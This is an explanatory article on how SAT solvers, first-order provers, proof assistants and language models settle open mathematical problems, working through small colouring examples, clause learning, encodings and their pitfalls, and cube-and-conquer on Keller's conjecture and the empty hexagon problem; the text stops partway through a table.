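# SAT solvers, theorem provers and language models on open mathematical problems

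## What SAT solvers, theorem provers and language models do

Mathematicians now settle open questions with several kinds of computer program, which differ in their inputs, their outputs and the kinds of mistakes that can occur. A SAT solver works through the true/false combinations of a finite problem. A first-order prover derives statements from axioms. A proof assistant checks proofs written by a person or another program. A language model, which is a neural network trained on text, produces proofs, ideas and code. Which program suits a question depends first on whether the question is finite.

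A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers a, b, c with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4, 5. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, used SAT solvers to show that any colouring of the numbers from 1 to 7,825 in red and blue leaves some triple all in one colour. The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured so that no triple is all one colour. There are finitely many ways to colour the numbers from 1 to 7,825, but the total, 2^7825, has 2,356 digits, so no computer could check them one by one.

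A graph consists of points (vertices) and lines between them (edges). A cycle is a route along edges that returns to its start without visiting any other vertex twice, and a bridge is an edge whose removal would split a connected piece of the graph in two. The cycle double cover conjecture held that every graph without bridges has a list of cycles in which each edge appears exactly twice. It excluded graphs with bridges because no cycle can contain a bridge. For example, the graph with four vertices and an edge between every pair has three different cycles that pass through all four vertices. Each uses four of the six edges, and together they use every edge twice.

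Whether a single graph has a cycle double cover is also a finite problem. Geelen (2026), in *OpenAI's proof of the Cycle Double Cover Theorem*, uses an equivalent form in which each edge gets two different colours and each colour occurs an even number of times at every vertex. With eight colours there are 28 possible pairs for each edge, and a program could search through the combinations. But there are infinitely many graphs, and checking every graph with up to thirty vertices would not prove the result for graphs with thirty-one.

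GPT 5.6, a language model from OpenAI, produced a proof for all of them, which OpenAI announced in July 2026. *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by OpenAI* (Oum, 2026) rewrites it in a form suitable for advanced undergraduates. The argument applies to any graph, so there is no need to check the infinite list one by one. Older results reduce the problem to graphs with three edges at each vertex, and give every edge a non-zero string of three bits so that the strings at each vertex add up to zero (with 1 + 1 counting as 0). The proof then uses the eight possible three-bit strings as colours, and shows by linear algebra that suitable pairs of colours can always be chosen for all the edges.

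### Three kinds of question

The colouring example contains two different tasks. The first, at 7,824, is to find an object, in this case a colouring. Anyone can check a colouring against the list of triples, which according to Heule and colleagues takes a second. At 7,825 the task is to show that no such object exists at that size. There is no colouring to check, so a reader must either trust the search or have a record of it that a separate program can check. Heule and colleagues thought that a solver's answer alone was not enough to establish a theorem, and produced such a record. The graph question adds a third task, proving a statement for all sizes, where the answer is an argument.

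A single counterexample refutes a general statement, so disproving one often means finding an object. Proving that no solution exists at a fixed size can also settle an infinite question. The problem for which the mathematician Ronald Graham had offered $100 was about colouring all the positive integers. Any valid colouring of them would include a valid colouring of the first 7,825, which is impossible, so no valid colouring of all the positive integers exists.

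Success at a fixed size is much less significant. In *The Science of Brute Force*, Heule and Kullmann (2017) report that three colours suffice for the numbers up to ten million. The three-colour version of the infinite question remained as open as before, and they thought it conceivable that nobody would ever know the answer.

### What goes in, what comes out and what goes wrong

Boolean satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by assigning true or false to each of its variables. The formula is a set of clauses that must all hold at once. Each clause lists variables or negated variables, at least one of which must be true. For the colouring question, there is one variable per number, true for red and false for blue, and each triple contributes two clauses. For 3, 4, 5, one clause requires at least one red number among the three and the other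 requires at least one blue. Specialists call this translation into clauses an encoding. In *To Have Machines Make Math Proofs, Turn Them Into a Puzzle*, a November 2025 interview in Quanta Magazine, Marijn Heule compares a formula to a very big sudoku in which every cell holds a zero or a one.

A SAT solver takes such a formula and returns either values that satisfy it or "unsatisfiable", meaning that no such values exist. It may also run out of time and return neither. Solvers that rely on local search, which alter a trial set of values step by step until it works, can find solutions but cannot show that none exist. Anyone can check a set of values by substituting it into the clauses, but a wrong "unsatisfiable" looks the same as a right one. Heule and Kullmann point out that fast solvers depend on complicated techniques that can hide errors in both programming and reasoning. Modern solvers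 can therefore write a proof file, a list of their steps that a separate and simpler program checks. This check does not catch a bad encoding, which leads the solver to answer a different question correctly. Heule and colleagues kept their encoding program to 19 lines so that a person could check it by hand.

A variable in a SAT formula stands for a single fact, such as "5 is red", and a formula has only finitely many variables. First-order logic can also express statements about all objects of some sort, for instance that x times y equals y times x for every x and y. A first-order prover, such as Vampire or E, takes axioms and a conjecture in this logic. *Lean on Vampire Proofs (Short Paper)* (2026) explains that Vampire negates the conjecture, turns the result into clauses and derives consequences in search of a contradiction, which would prove the conjecture. One run can thus cover infinitely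 many cases. For example, groups are sets with an operation somewhat like multiplication, and a prover can show for groups of every size that if every element times itself gives the identity, then the order of multiplication never matters.

The boundary with SAT solving is not sharp, since *The Vampire Diary* (2025) describes how Vampire now combines the two methods in one search. Vampire's guarantees are weaker than a SAT solver's, though. According to *When Agda met Vampire* (2026), the program stops only when it can report a theorem or a non-theorem, or when it exceeds a resource limit set by the user. The limit is needed because no procedure can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is valid. A wrong answer could come from an error in one of Vampire's roughly 200 inference rules, and *Lean on Vampire Proofs (Short Paper)* presents a way to recheck the steps with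 the proof assistant Lean. The user could also cause a wrong answer by supplying axioms that contradict each other, since such axioms make every conjecture provable.

A proof assistant such as Lean checks a proof of a statement, both written in a formal language, and either accepts the proof or reports an error. Tao (2024), in *Machine assisted proof*, shows how fussy the language can be with the example of a^b, which the software may be unable to interpret without the number types of a and b, since 0^0 has slightly different interpretations for different types. He names two ways an accepted proof could mislead. The checking program could have a bug, which is why developers keep it as small as possible. Or the definitions in the formal statement could differ subtly from what mathematicians mean, so the software would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Tao considers either unlikely,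 especially when the formal proof closely follows a human one. That reassurance is weaker when a machine wrote both the statement and the proof.

Effort has been the larger obstacle. Tao estimated in 2024 that a formal proof was about 20 times as hard to write as an ordinary one, and cited Kevin Buzzard's estimate that formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem would take at least five years. But he saw no fundamental obstacle to making formal proofs easier to write than ordinary ones, especially with more help from AI and other tools, and thought this would transform mathematics.

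A language model takes in ordinary text and produces text, which may be a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, a program that searches for an object, an encoding for a SAT solver or code for Lean. A user can ask it any of the three kinds of question, but the way it works doesn't guarantee that the output is right. A wrong proof from a language model can read as well as a correct one, and Tao wrote of "plausible-looking nonsense". In the same article, two years before the cycle double cover proof, he expected the models to become valuable assistants but treated a system that solves complex mathematical problems autonomously as science fiction. The output still needs checking, and in the Quanta Magazine interview Heule suggests how the programs could share the work. The language model would split a large statement into pieces, automated reasoning would prove each piece or return a counterexample,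 and Lean would confirm that the pieces together prove the original statement.

### NP, NP-complete and NP-hard

Claims about SAT solvers usually use three terms from complexity theory, the study of how the running time of algorithms grows with the size of the input. The first two, P and NP, are classes of yes/no problems. Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, defines P as the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is bounded by a fixed polynomial in the input length n, such as n² or n³. NP, which stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time", contains the problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. For example, a divisor other than 1 and itself certifies that a number is composite, and a satisfying assignment of values certifies that a formula is satisfiable. Every problem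 in P is also in NP, but whether the two classes are the same is an open question.

A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every problem in NP has a fast translation into it, which turns each instance (a particular input) into an instance with the same answer. A problem is NP-hard if those translations exist, whether or not it is in NP. An NP-hard problem is therefore at least as hard, in the worst case, as every problem in NP, and it may be harder. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is NP-hard. Anyone can measure a proposed route, but nobody knows a fast way to confirm in general that no shorter one exists.

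Cook (1971) proved that SAT is NP-complete, the first such proof for any problem, in *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures*. The term "NP-complete" did not yet exist, and the paper was about tautologies, the formulas that are true whatever values their variables take. The proof encodes the whole run of a computing machine as one formula. Some variables record which symbol is on each square of the machine's tape at each step, while others record its internal state and the position of its reading head. Clauses force every step to follow from the one before, and a final condition requires the machine to accept. The formula is therefore satisfiable exactly when an accepting run exists.

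Leonid Levin independently developed a similar notion and gave six examples, including satisfiability. A year after Cook's result, Richard Karp showed that 20 other natural problems were NP-complete. Any problem in NP can be encoded as SAT, so a good SAT solver can be applied to all of them.

NP requires short, quickly checkable certificates only for "yes" answers. A colouring of 1 to 7,824 is such a certificate. Showing that 1 to 7,825 has no colouring is the opposite task, and theorists doubt that short certificates always exist for tasks of that kind. If they are right, then, as Cook explains, no proof system has short proofs for all unsatisfiable formulas, and some proof files must be enormous. Statements about all sizes are related to NP only indirectly, through their formal proofs. A program can check a formal proof quickly, so the question of whether a given statement has a proof of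 at most a given length is in NP, provided the input gives that length in unary (as that many 1s). Terms such as "NP" and "NP-hard" describe classes of instances, so a single instance, such as the colouring of 1 to 7,825, cannot be NP-hard.

### Credit, and the word "routinely"

Nearly every result in this field raises the question of who or what solved the problem. GPT 5.6 supplied the proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, but the proof, which uses linear algebra, depends on older theorems by François Jaeger, Herbert Fleischner and others. In the colouring problem, the solvers carried out the search, while people chose the encoding and adjusted the search rules by hand. Heule told Quanta Magazine that he had always solved open problems together with mathematicians who had already spent years on them, and that alone he "would have gotten nowhere".

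A claim that a class of problems is "routinely solved" can be tested only if it names the class, the sizes of the instances, the time limit and the share of instances solved within that limit. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023) calls SAT both the embodiment of worst-case hardness and a central means of solving a wide variety of problems efficiently. Tao stressed that because satisfiability is NP-complete, the solvers "do not scale past a certain point". Solvers can be efficient on the instances people actually bring to them and still become impractical as instances grow.

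## How a SAT solver settles a small mathematical question

The colouring problem with 7,825 numbers produces a formula far too large to follow by hand, but a smaller problem with the same structure fits on a page. The question is whether the numbers from 1 to 5 can be coloured red and blue so that no sum a + b = c has all its numbers in one colour. Since a and b may be equal, the sum 1 + 1 = 2 means that 1 and 2 need different colours. *Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) answers the question in a few lines of ordinary reasoning. A reader could also check all 32 colourings, but a SAT solver needs far fewer steps.

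### The formula

The encoding follows the one for Pythagorean triples, with variables x1 to x5 (true for red, false for blue) and two clauses for each of the six sums that stay within 5.

| Sum | Not all blue | Not all red |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | x1 or x2 | not x1 or not x2 |
| 1 + 2 = 3 | x1 or x2 or x3 | not x1 or not x2 or not x3 |
| 1 + 3 = 4 | x1 or x3 or x4 | not x1 or not x3 or not x4 |
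| 1 + 4 = 5 | x1 or x4 or x5 | not x1 or not x4 or not x5 |
| 2 + 2 = 4 | x2 or x4 | not x2 or not x4 |
| 2 + 3 = 5 | x2 or x3 or x5 | not x2 or not x3 or not x5 |

The clauses for 1 + 2 = 3 add nothing, because 1 and 2 already have different colours, but they do no harm.

### Solving it by hand

The solver starts by setting a variable to true or false, here x1 to true. It then looks for clauses in which every entry but one is already false. The remaining entry must be true, and setting it may leave another clause with only one open entry. This chain of forced steps is called unit propagation.

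1. Since x1 is true, (not x1 or not x2) forces x2 to be false.
2. Since x2 is false, (x2 or x4) forces x4 to be true.
3. Since x1 and x4 are true, (not x1 or not x3 or not x4) forces x3 to be false.
4. For the same reason, (not x1 or not x4 or not x5) forces x5 to be false.
5. Now 2, 3 and 5 are all blue, and every entry of (x2 or x3 or x5) is false.

The solver's only choice was to set x1 to true, so no valid colouring has x1 true. It records this as a new clause, "not x1", and propagates again. With x1 false, x2 must be true, x4 must be false, and x3 and x5 must be true. The numbers 2, 3 and 5 are then red, which violates the clause (not x2 or not x3 or not x5). This second failure doesn't depend on any choice, so the formula has no solution and the solver returns "unsatisfiable". The proof file needs only two lines, the clause "not x1" and the empty clause, which no values can satisfy.

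For the numbers from 1 to 4, the four clauses that contain x5 drop out. Choosing x1 true again forces x2 false, x4 true and x3 false, but this time every clause holds. This colours 1 and 4 red and 2 and 3 blue. So 4 is the largest n for which the numbers from 1 to n have a valid two-colouring, which mathematicians write as S(2) = 4, after Issai Schur.

### From backtracking to clause learning

Much of this procedure dates from the early 1960s and is called DPLL, after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. A DPLL solver makes a choice, propagates, and after a failure returns to the latest choice that still has an untried value. If both values of the first choice fail, the formula has no solution. On the five-number formula, DPLL does the same work as a modern solver, since it tries x1 true, then x1 false, and stops. The two methods differ when a failure comes after a long series of choices,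 most of them unrelated to it.

A modern solver records which clause forced each value so that it can find the choices that led to a failure. These records form the implication graph, which has an arrow from each value to every value it helped to force. In the example, arrows run from x1 to x2, from x2 to x4, from x1 and x4 to both x3 and x5, and from x2, x3 and x5 to the failure.

The solver traces these arrows backwards using a rule called resolution. If one clause contains a variable and another contains its negation, at least one of their remaining entries must be true, so those entries form a valid new clause. The solver starts from the broken clause (x2 or x3 or x5) and resolves it with the clause that forced x5, which gives (x2 or x3 or not x1 or not x4). Resolving with the clauses that forced x3, x4 and x2, in that order, gives (x2 or not x1 or not x4), (x2 or not x1) and (not x1).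 Each new clause follows from the formula, so a learned clause never removes a solution.

The gain is easier to see in a longer search, such as this example from *Conflict-Driven Clause Learning SAT Solvers* (Marques-Silva, Lynce and Malik, 2008), with the variables renamed as letters. The solver sets p false at its second choice, q false at its third and r false at its fifth. The fourth choice is irrelevant. The clauses (q or r or not s), (r or not t) and (s or t or u) then force s false, t false and u true. With u true, (not u or not v) and (p or not u or not w) force v and w false, which violates the clause (v or w).

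Every path from r to the failure passes through u, so the solver can stop tracing there and learn (p or not u). It then undoes the third, fourth and fifth choices together, returning to the second, where p is false and the new clause immediately forces u false. If it had traced all the way back to r, it would have learned the longer clause (p or q or r) and gone back only as far as the third choice. A DPLL solver would only switch r, and it could reach the same conflict between p and u many more times.

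### What each part adds to speed

Clause learning fails on some families of formulas, but in one large comparison it mattered more than any other part of the solver. In *Empirical Study of the Anatomy of Modern SAT Solvers*, Katebi, Sakallah and Marques-Silva (2011) took 1,000 formulas from twelve application areas and shuffled each in ten ways. They ran the solver MiniSat on all 10,000 versions for up to 1,000 seconds each, then repeated the runs with one part disabled or replaced by an older method.

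| Configuration | Runs solved out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Everything switched on | 9,068 |
| No restarts | 8,653 |
| Older method of propagation | 8,409 |
| Older rule for choosing variables | 6,932 |
| No clause learning | 4,837 |

Propagation takes up most of a solver's running time. Older solvers updated a counter for every affected clause whenever a variable changed. Chaff, a solver from 2001, watches only two entries per clause. While neither is false, the clause can't be broken or force a variable's value, so the solver ignores it. When a watched entry becomes false, the solver looks for a replacement, and if there is none, the other watched entry must be true. Undoing a choice requires no updates to the watched entries.

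The choice of variable matters even with five numbers. If the solver had started with x3, no clause would have forced anything, and it would have needed a second choice. Chaff's rule, VSIDS, gives each variable a score, raises it whenever the variable takes part in a failure, and gradually lowers old scores. The solver then picks the variable with the highest score.

The older rule in the comparison counts how often each entry occurs in clauses that don't yet hold. It was a weak baseline, solving fewer runs than choosing variables at random, which solved 7,325. It is less clear why VSIDS works. In many formulas the variables fall into tightly linked groups, and *Understanding VSIDS Branching Heuristics in Conflict-Driven Clause-Learning SAT Solvers* (2015) reports that VSIDS favours the variables that connect different groups. The paper presents this only as a possible explanation.

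Solvers restart at intervals because a few unlucky early choices can leave them stuck for a very long time in a part of the search that contains no solution. A restart drops all current choices but keeps the learned clauses and usually the scores. MiniSat restarts after 100 failures, then after another 100, then 200, 100, 100, 200, 400 and so on. In the tests, restarts added 303 solved runs on satisfiable formulas and 112 on unsatisfiable ones. On formulas about term rewriting, however, MiniSat solved 446 runs without restarts and 420 with them. *Towards a Complexity-theoretic Understanding of Restarts in SAT solvers* (2020) proves that restarts make certain simplified solvers exponentially faster on some formulas but make no essential difference for other simplified solvers.

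Solvers also have to delete learned clauses, because each failure adds at least one, and as they accumulate they fill memory and slow propagation. Solvers tend to keep short clauses and those that have recently contributed to failures. According to *Too much information* (2022), it is still largely unknown whether deletion has any benefit beyond keeping the collection manageable. *Rethinking Clause Management for CDCL SAT Solvers* (2026) proposes a two-stage rule that considers both where a clause came from and how the search has used it. With this rule, the solver Kissat solved 60 formulas from a set about arithmetic circuits, compared with 56 using one stage alone and 53 using the other.

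Katebi and colleagues drew their formulas from fields such as hardware verification, planning and cryptanalysis, so their ranking may not carry over to colouring problems. The overall progress is easier to establish. In *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) ran solvers from three decades on the same machines, using the 400 formulas from the 2022 SAT Competition. The 1997 version of GRASP, the solver that introduced clause learning, solved 7. Chaff solved 47, a 2008 version of MiniSat 190 and a 2021 version of Kissat 284. A DPLL solver from 1992 solved 14, twice as many as GRASP, so clause learning alone was evidently not enough to produce these gains. Biere and colleagues acknowledge a stake in the result, since they help organise the competition and also enter it.

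### Local search

Local search starts with a value for every variable and changes one value at a time to reduce the number of broken clauses. For the numbers from 1 to 4, suppose it starts with everything red, which breaks four clauses. Turning 2 blue leaves only one broken clause, the one for 1 + 3 = 4. Turning 3 blue repairs it, and the search has found the colouring after two changes. For the numbers from 1 to 5, each of the 32 colourings breaks some clause, so the search would run until someone stopped it.

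Modern solvers therefore use local search to aid clause learning. Biere and colleagues list random walks as the new feature of a 2022 version of Kissat. That version solved three to five more satisfiable formulas than its 2021 predecessor on each of the four competition sets from 2019 to 2022. The gain is small for sets of 400 formulas, and other changes between the versions may account for some of it.

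### Symmetry breaking

Swapping red and blue turns any valid colouring into another valid colouring. So if a valid colouring exists, there is one in which 1 is red, and the solver only needs to look for colourings of that kind. Adding the clause (x1) restricts the search to them. Propagation alone then shows that the five-number formula has no solution.

With two colours this halves the work at best, but the number of equivalent colourings grows quickly as colours are added. *A Customized SAT-based Solver for Graph Coloring* (2025) points out that k colours can be exchanged in k! ways, which makes 120 for five colours. Heule worked on the same kind of question with five colours and the numbers up to 161, using clauses to exclude equivalent colourings. These give the first colour to 1 and the second to 2. Two colours can't cover 1 to 5, so at least one of 3, 4 and 5 must have another colour.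 The clauses give the third colour to 4 if 4 has neither of the first two, otherwise to 3 if 3 has neither, and otherwise to 5.

### Choosing an encoding

With more than two colours, one variable per number is not enough, so the usual encoding has a variable for each pair of a number and a colour. Some clauses give every number at least one colour, and others rule out any sum whose numbers all have the same colour. Clauses that prevent a number from having two colours are optional if the question is only whether a colouring exists, because a number with two colours could keep either. Heule writes out the two-colour formula for 1 to 4 in this way, with 8 variables and 16 clauses, compared with 4 and 8 in the encoding above.

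The size of such formulas depends mainly on the number of sums. Vicenzi, Christofferson and colleagues (2026), in *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions*, coloured the numbers from 1 to 207 in five colours under a weaker rule that applies only to sums in which a and b differ. Their formula has 1,035 variables and 56,334 clauses, of which 53,045 rule out sums whose numbers all share a colour. Another 2,070 prevent a number from having two colours, with ten clauses for each number because five colours form ten pairs. A solver found a colouring in about 107 seconds.

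Listing pairs takes many clauses when a rule covers many variables. Requiring that at most one of 100 variables is true takes 4,950 clauses, one for each pair. Extra variables, called auxiliary variables, make the formula much smaller. The 100 variables can be arranged in a grid of ten rows and ten columns, with one new variable for each row and each column. Two clauses per original variable make its row and column variables true whenever it is true. Listing pairs of rows and pairs of columns then ensures that at most one row and one column are true, so at most one original variable can be true. This takes 200 + 45 + 45 = 290 clauses and 20 new variables. In *Near-Optimal Encodings of Cardinality Constraints*, Krapivin, Przybocki and Subercaseaux (2026) found an encoding that is slightly smaller than the grid encoding for large numbers of variables. They also proved that any encoding for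 n variables, with n at least 8, needs at least 2n + √(n+1) − 2 clauses, which is 209 for 100 variables after rounding up.

The savings are much larger for rules that involve counting. *Links of minimum degree and exact covering numbers* (Gippini Requeijo, 2026) proves that nine is the smallest number of 24-point blocks that can cover every triple of 39 points. The proof has to rule out a cover with eight blocks, each containing exactly 24 points. Without auxiliary variables, a formula could express "at most 24" only by listing every set of 25 points, which takes about 15 billion clauses for a single block. An older encoding with auxiliary variables that Krapivin and colleagues cite takes fewer than 273 clauses.

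A smaller formula isn't always quicker to solve. With some encodings, unit propagation finds every value that a rule forces, while with others the solver may have to find some of them by trial and error. Specialists have generally considered it essential that unit propagation find them all. Krapivin and colleagues doubt this, because one of their encodings lacks this property and was still competitive in preliminary tests.

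A formula may also leave out mathematical knowledge that would speed up the search. Barnoff and Bright (2026), in *Improving SAT Solvers on Orthogonal Latin Square Problems*, searched for pairs of ten-by-ten grids of a special form. In each grid, each of ten symbols appears once in every row and column, and overlaying the two grids produces every pair of symbols exactly once. On the hardest cases, the solver CaDiCaL found nothing within seven days. When Barnoff and Bright connected it to a program that uses a classical method to check whether a completed grid has a partner, CaDiCaL solved the same cases in a median of about 5,100 seconds.

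### How encodings go wrong

*The Cardinality of Identifying Code Sets for Soccer Ball Graph* (2024) lists three things a reader of a solver-based proof must still trust: the encoding, the program that writes it out, and the program that checks the proof file. Most of the common mistakes in the first two are easy to reproduce on the colouring formula.

- If the encoder leaves out the sums with equal numbers, the formula for 1 to 5 becomes satisfiable. The solver may return a colouring with 1, 2 and 4 in red and 3 and 5 in blue. Checking it against the original question exposes the error, because 1 + 1 = 2 is all red.
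- If the range runs one number too far, a formula meant for 1 to 4 is really the formula for 1 to 5. The solver correctly reports that it is unsatisfiable, and the user wrongly concludes that even four numbers have no valid colouring.
- Two symmetry-breaking clauses may each be correct and still be wrong together. Fixing 1 as red is harmless, and so is fixing 3 as red. Adding both makes the formula for 1 to 4 unsatisfiable, because 1 and 3 have different colours in every valid colouring.
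- Two facts may share a variable. Vicenzi and colleagues number their variables as 5(v − 1) + c for number v and colour c. With a 4 in place of the 5, "v has colour 5" and "v + 1 has colour 1" would be the same variable, and the formula would exclude many valid colourings.
- Auxiliary variables may lack some of their clauses. If the grid of 100 variables lacks the clauses that link variables to columns, the solver can return two true variables in the same row.
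- To list all solutions, a user adds a clause that excludes each one as the solver finds it. If such a clause is too short, it also excludes solutions that the solver hasn't yet found, and the list looks complete when it isn't.

An encoding error can leave a formula with too few constraints or too many. With too few, the solver may return a false solution, which a direct check will catch, but if the formula is still unsatisfiable, so is the correct one. Extra constraints don't make a solution invalid, but they can make the formula unsatisfiable when the correct one has a solution. Vicenzi and colleagues added constraints on purpose, fixing 14 colours and a repeating pattern taken from a note by Fred Rowley. Their colouring of 1 to 207 is valid, but if the solver had found none, colourings without that pattern could still have existed.

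The dangerous error is therefore an overly strong constraint in a formula that the solver reports as unsatisfiable. Checking the proof file won't reveal it. One simple test is to add a known solution to the formula and see whether the solver accepts it. With the overlong range, adding the colouring of 1 to 4 would still give "unsatisfiable", which would reveal the mistake.

Researchers who rely on an "unsatisfiable" result also check that their formulas encode the problem correctly. Gippini Requeijo generated each of 2,370 formulas with two separately programmed encoders, and solvers found all 4,740 versions unsatisfiable. This catches programming errors, but both encoders could share a mathematical mistake. *The Ultimate Fate of Life Is Not Shared* (2026) concerns Conway's Game of Life, in which a cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbours, so there are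 only 512 possible inputs. For each input, the accompanying program tests that the formula is satisfiable with the correct next state and unsatisfiable with the wrong one. It does this for two encodings, each in four variants, which takes 8,192 solver calls.

Symmetry-breaking clauses need special care because they deliberately remove genuine solutions. A dozen lines of code generate Heule's basic formula, but the symmetry-breaking clauses are more complicated, so Heule produced a separate proof that adding them could not make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

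A mathematician can also prove the whole encoding correct. *EFX Need Not Exist* (2026) is about dividing goods among people so that nobody envies another person's share once any single item is removed from it. A solver ran for about 20 hours and found a case with three people and eight goods in which no such division exists. The paper warns that SAT formulations "can be very fragile", and it includes a Lean proof that the formula is satisfiable exactly when a counterexample exists.

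*A Nonexistence Certificate for Projective Planes of Order Ten* (2019) describes a new check of part of a famous computer search. The researchers kept the encoding simple to make bugs less likely, and while testing it they found bugs in the earlier searches.

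## How SAT solvers settled large combinatorial problems

A solver needs only one choice to show that the numbers from 1 to 5 have no valid colouring with two colours. Showing the same for the numbers from 1 to 161 with five colours took more than 14 years of processor time, and Heule found the problem far beyond standard solvers. Large problems like this one become manageable only after people use mathematics to turn the question into a finite one, write it as a compact formula that lets the solver detect failures early, and split that formula into thousands or millions of cases, a method called cube-and-conquer.

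### Making the question finite

Colouring problems are easy to reduce to a finite check, because a single n for which the numbers from 1 to n have no valid colouring settles the matter. It is harder to know whether such an n exists. For sums a + b = c, Schur proved in 1917 that one exists for any number of colours. A sharper bound from 1973 implies that no five-colouring extends beyond 321, and Geoffrey Exoo had found one that reaches 160. There was no such theorem for Pythagorean triples. The longest known two-colouring reached 7,664, and Heule and colleagues didn't know in advance whether there was a limit.

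Geometric problems take more work, because points can lie in infinitely many positions. In the 1930s Esther Klein noticed that any five points in the plane, no three of them on a line, include four that form a convex quadrilateral (one without dents). Paul Erdős later asked about empty polygons, which are convex polygons with corners in the set and no other point of the set inside. Heiko Harborth proved in 1978 that ten points always contain an empty pentagon, and J. D. Horton constructed arbitrarily large sets without an empty heptagon. In 2006 two mathematicians independently proved that every large enough set contains an empty hexagon, but the smallest such size was known only to be between 30 and 1,717. Heule and Scheucher (2024) showed in *Happy Ending* that it is 30.

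Their reduction replaces the points' coordinates with a formula that has one variable for each triple of points. With the points numbered from left to right, the variable records whether the last point of the triple lies above or below the line through the other two. Thirty points give 4,060 triples, and the values of these variables determine which points lie inside which triangles, and therefore which hexagons are empty.

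Some combinations of answers don't correspond to any real set of points, and the formula excludes only some of them. An "unsatisfiable" result still holds for all real sets of points, but a satisfying assignment may not describe one. Heule and Scheucher also proved that any 24 points contain an empty hexagon or a convex heptagon, which may have points inside. For 23 points, the solver found millions of patterns with neither, but every pattern they tested was impossible to draw, so 23 points might already be enough. The main result doesn't have this uncertainty, because Mark Overmars had found an actual set of 29 points without an empty hexagon.

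Keller's conjecture required the most mathematics. Ott-Heinrich Keller proposed in 1930 that, in any number of dimensions, whenever equal cubes fill space without gaps or overlaps, two of them share a complete face. Oskar Perron proved this for up to six dimensions in 1940. John Mackey's 2002 counterexample refuted it for dimensions eight and above, leaving only dimension seven. Over three decades several mathematicians, most recently Andrzej Kisielewicz and Magdalena Łysakowska, reduced that case to a question about one finite graph.

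The vertices of the graph are the 279,936 strings of seven digits from 0 to 5. Each string gives the position of a cube in a repeating pattern, measured in thirds of the cube's side. Two strings are joined if they differ by exactly 3 in at least one place and also differ in at least one other place. A difference of 3 puts the cubes a full side apart in that direction, so they don't overlap, and the other difference means they don't share a complete face. Keller's conjecture holds in dimension seven exactly when no 128 vertices are all joined to one another. Brakensiek, Heule and colleagues (2019), in *The Resolution of Keller's Conjecture*, used a solver to show that there is no such set.

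### Writing a compact formula

A direct encoding of Keller's graph would have a variable for every vertex and a clause for every pair of vertices that isn't joined, which comes to billions of clauses. Brakensiek and colleagues used the fact that the vertices fall into 128 groups with no joined pair inside any group. A set of 128 mutually joined vertices must therefore contain exactly one from each group. The group determines whether each of a vertex's seven digits is in the range 0 to 2 or 3 to 5, which leaves three choices per digit. With auxiliary variables, the formula has 39,424 variables and 200,320 clauses.

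Solvers still couldn't handle the problem. General-purpose symmetry breaking would have made it solvable in a few years of processor time. Brakensiek and colleagues instead adapted Perron's old arguments to show that, if a solution exists, there is one in which 19 particular digits have known values. They then listed the possibilities for some of the remaining digits and kept one from each group of equivalent possibilities. This left 21,557 cases, which took 43 processor hours in total. A program checked most of the symmetry breaking, but the argument for the 19 digits is a proof on paper.

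The hexagon formula shows that size alone is a poor guide to how hard a formula is to solve. The first version had a clause for every six points, requiring that at least one of the 20 triangles among them contain another point. Unit propagation can't use such a clause until 19 of its 20 entries are false, and Heule and Scheucher estimated that the whole problem would take about 1,000 years of processor time. Then they noticed that the solver was removing some of the triangles as unnecessary, and worked out why. If six points form a convex hexagon and one particular triangle among them is empty, there must be an empty hexagon, because if there are points in the other triangles, some of them can replace corners of the hexagon to give a smaller one that is empty.

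The clauses based on this observation were much shorter, so although the formula grew from 1.2 million to 5.8 million clauses, the time for a sample case fell from 243 to 136 seconds. Auxiliary variables for partly built hexagons then reduced the formula to 667,005 clauses and the time to 45 seconds. Some further trimming cut the time to 39 seconds. These changes and a better way of splitting the problem brought the total down to about two years of processor time.

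The Pythagorean formula was small to begin with, with 6,494 variables and 18,944 clauses. If a number occurs in only one triple, it can always be given a colour that keeps the triple from being all one colour, so the triple can be removed. Removing it may leave other numbers in only one triple, and repeating the step until no such numbers remained left 3,745 variables and 14,672 clauses.

### Cube-and-conquer

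A cube is a list of assumed values for some of the variables. In the formula for the numbers 1 to 5, the variables x1 and x2 give four cubes: both true, only x1 true, only x2 true, and both false. Four solvers can work on these separately, and if all four report "unsatisfiable", the original formula is unsatisfiable. Heule, Kullmann, Wieringa and Biere developed the method around 2011 to compute van der Waerden numbers, which concern colourings that avoid evenly spaced numbers of one colour. On those problems it needed up to 20 times less computation than the fastest ordinary solver, according to *The SAT+CAS Method for Combinatorial Search with Applications to Best Matrices* (2019).

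A separate program, the look-ahead solver, chooses which variables to split on. It sets a variable to true, runs unit propagation and scores how much simpler the formula has become, then does the same with false. It multiplies the two scores and splits on the variable with the highest product, since a good split makes both halves easier. The score usually depends on how many clauses have become shorter, because short clauses soon force more values.

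The details of the score strongly affect the running time. Heule and colleagues estimated that the Pythagorean formula would take 300,000 processor hours with the default score, and 35,000 after they tuned the score's constants by hand. For five colours, most of the clauses that shrink come from the rule against one-coloured sums. These clauses dominated the usual score because they are short, but the clauses requiring every number to have a colour were a better guide. Favouring the colouring clauses in the score cut Heule's estimate from many decades of processor time to 14 years.

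The look-ahead solver stops splitting a case when it looks easy. On the Pythagorean formula, it stopped when about 3,000 clauses had only two literals left, which produced a million cubes. The shortest cube fixed 12 variables and the longest 49. Splitting every branch to 20 levels would also have given about a million cubes, but even splits perform badly on hard problems because some branches become easy much sooner than others.

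It is easy to see why splitting shortens the wait when there are many processors. It is less obvious that it can also reduce the total work. Clause learning concentrates on the variables involved in recent failures, which works well when a short proof of unsatisfiability is within reach and badly when there is none. Look-ahead is slower at each step but compares variables across the whole formula. Cube-and-conquer uses look-ahead until short proofs exist and then switches to clause learning. Heule and Scheucher measured the effect on the 24-point problem:

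| Cubes | Total processor time | Hardest cube |
|---|---|---|
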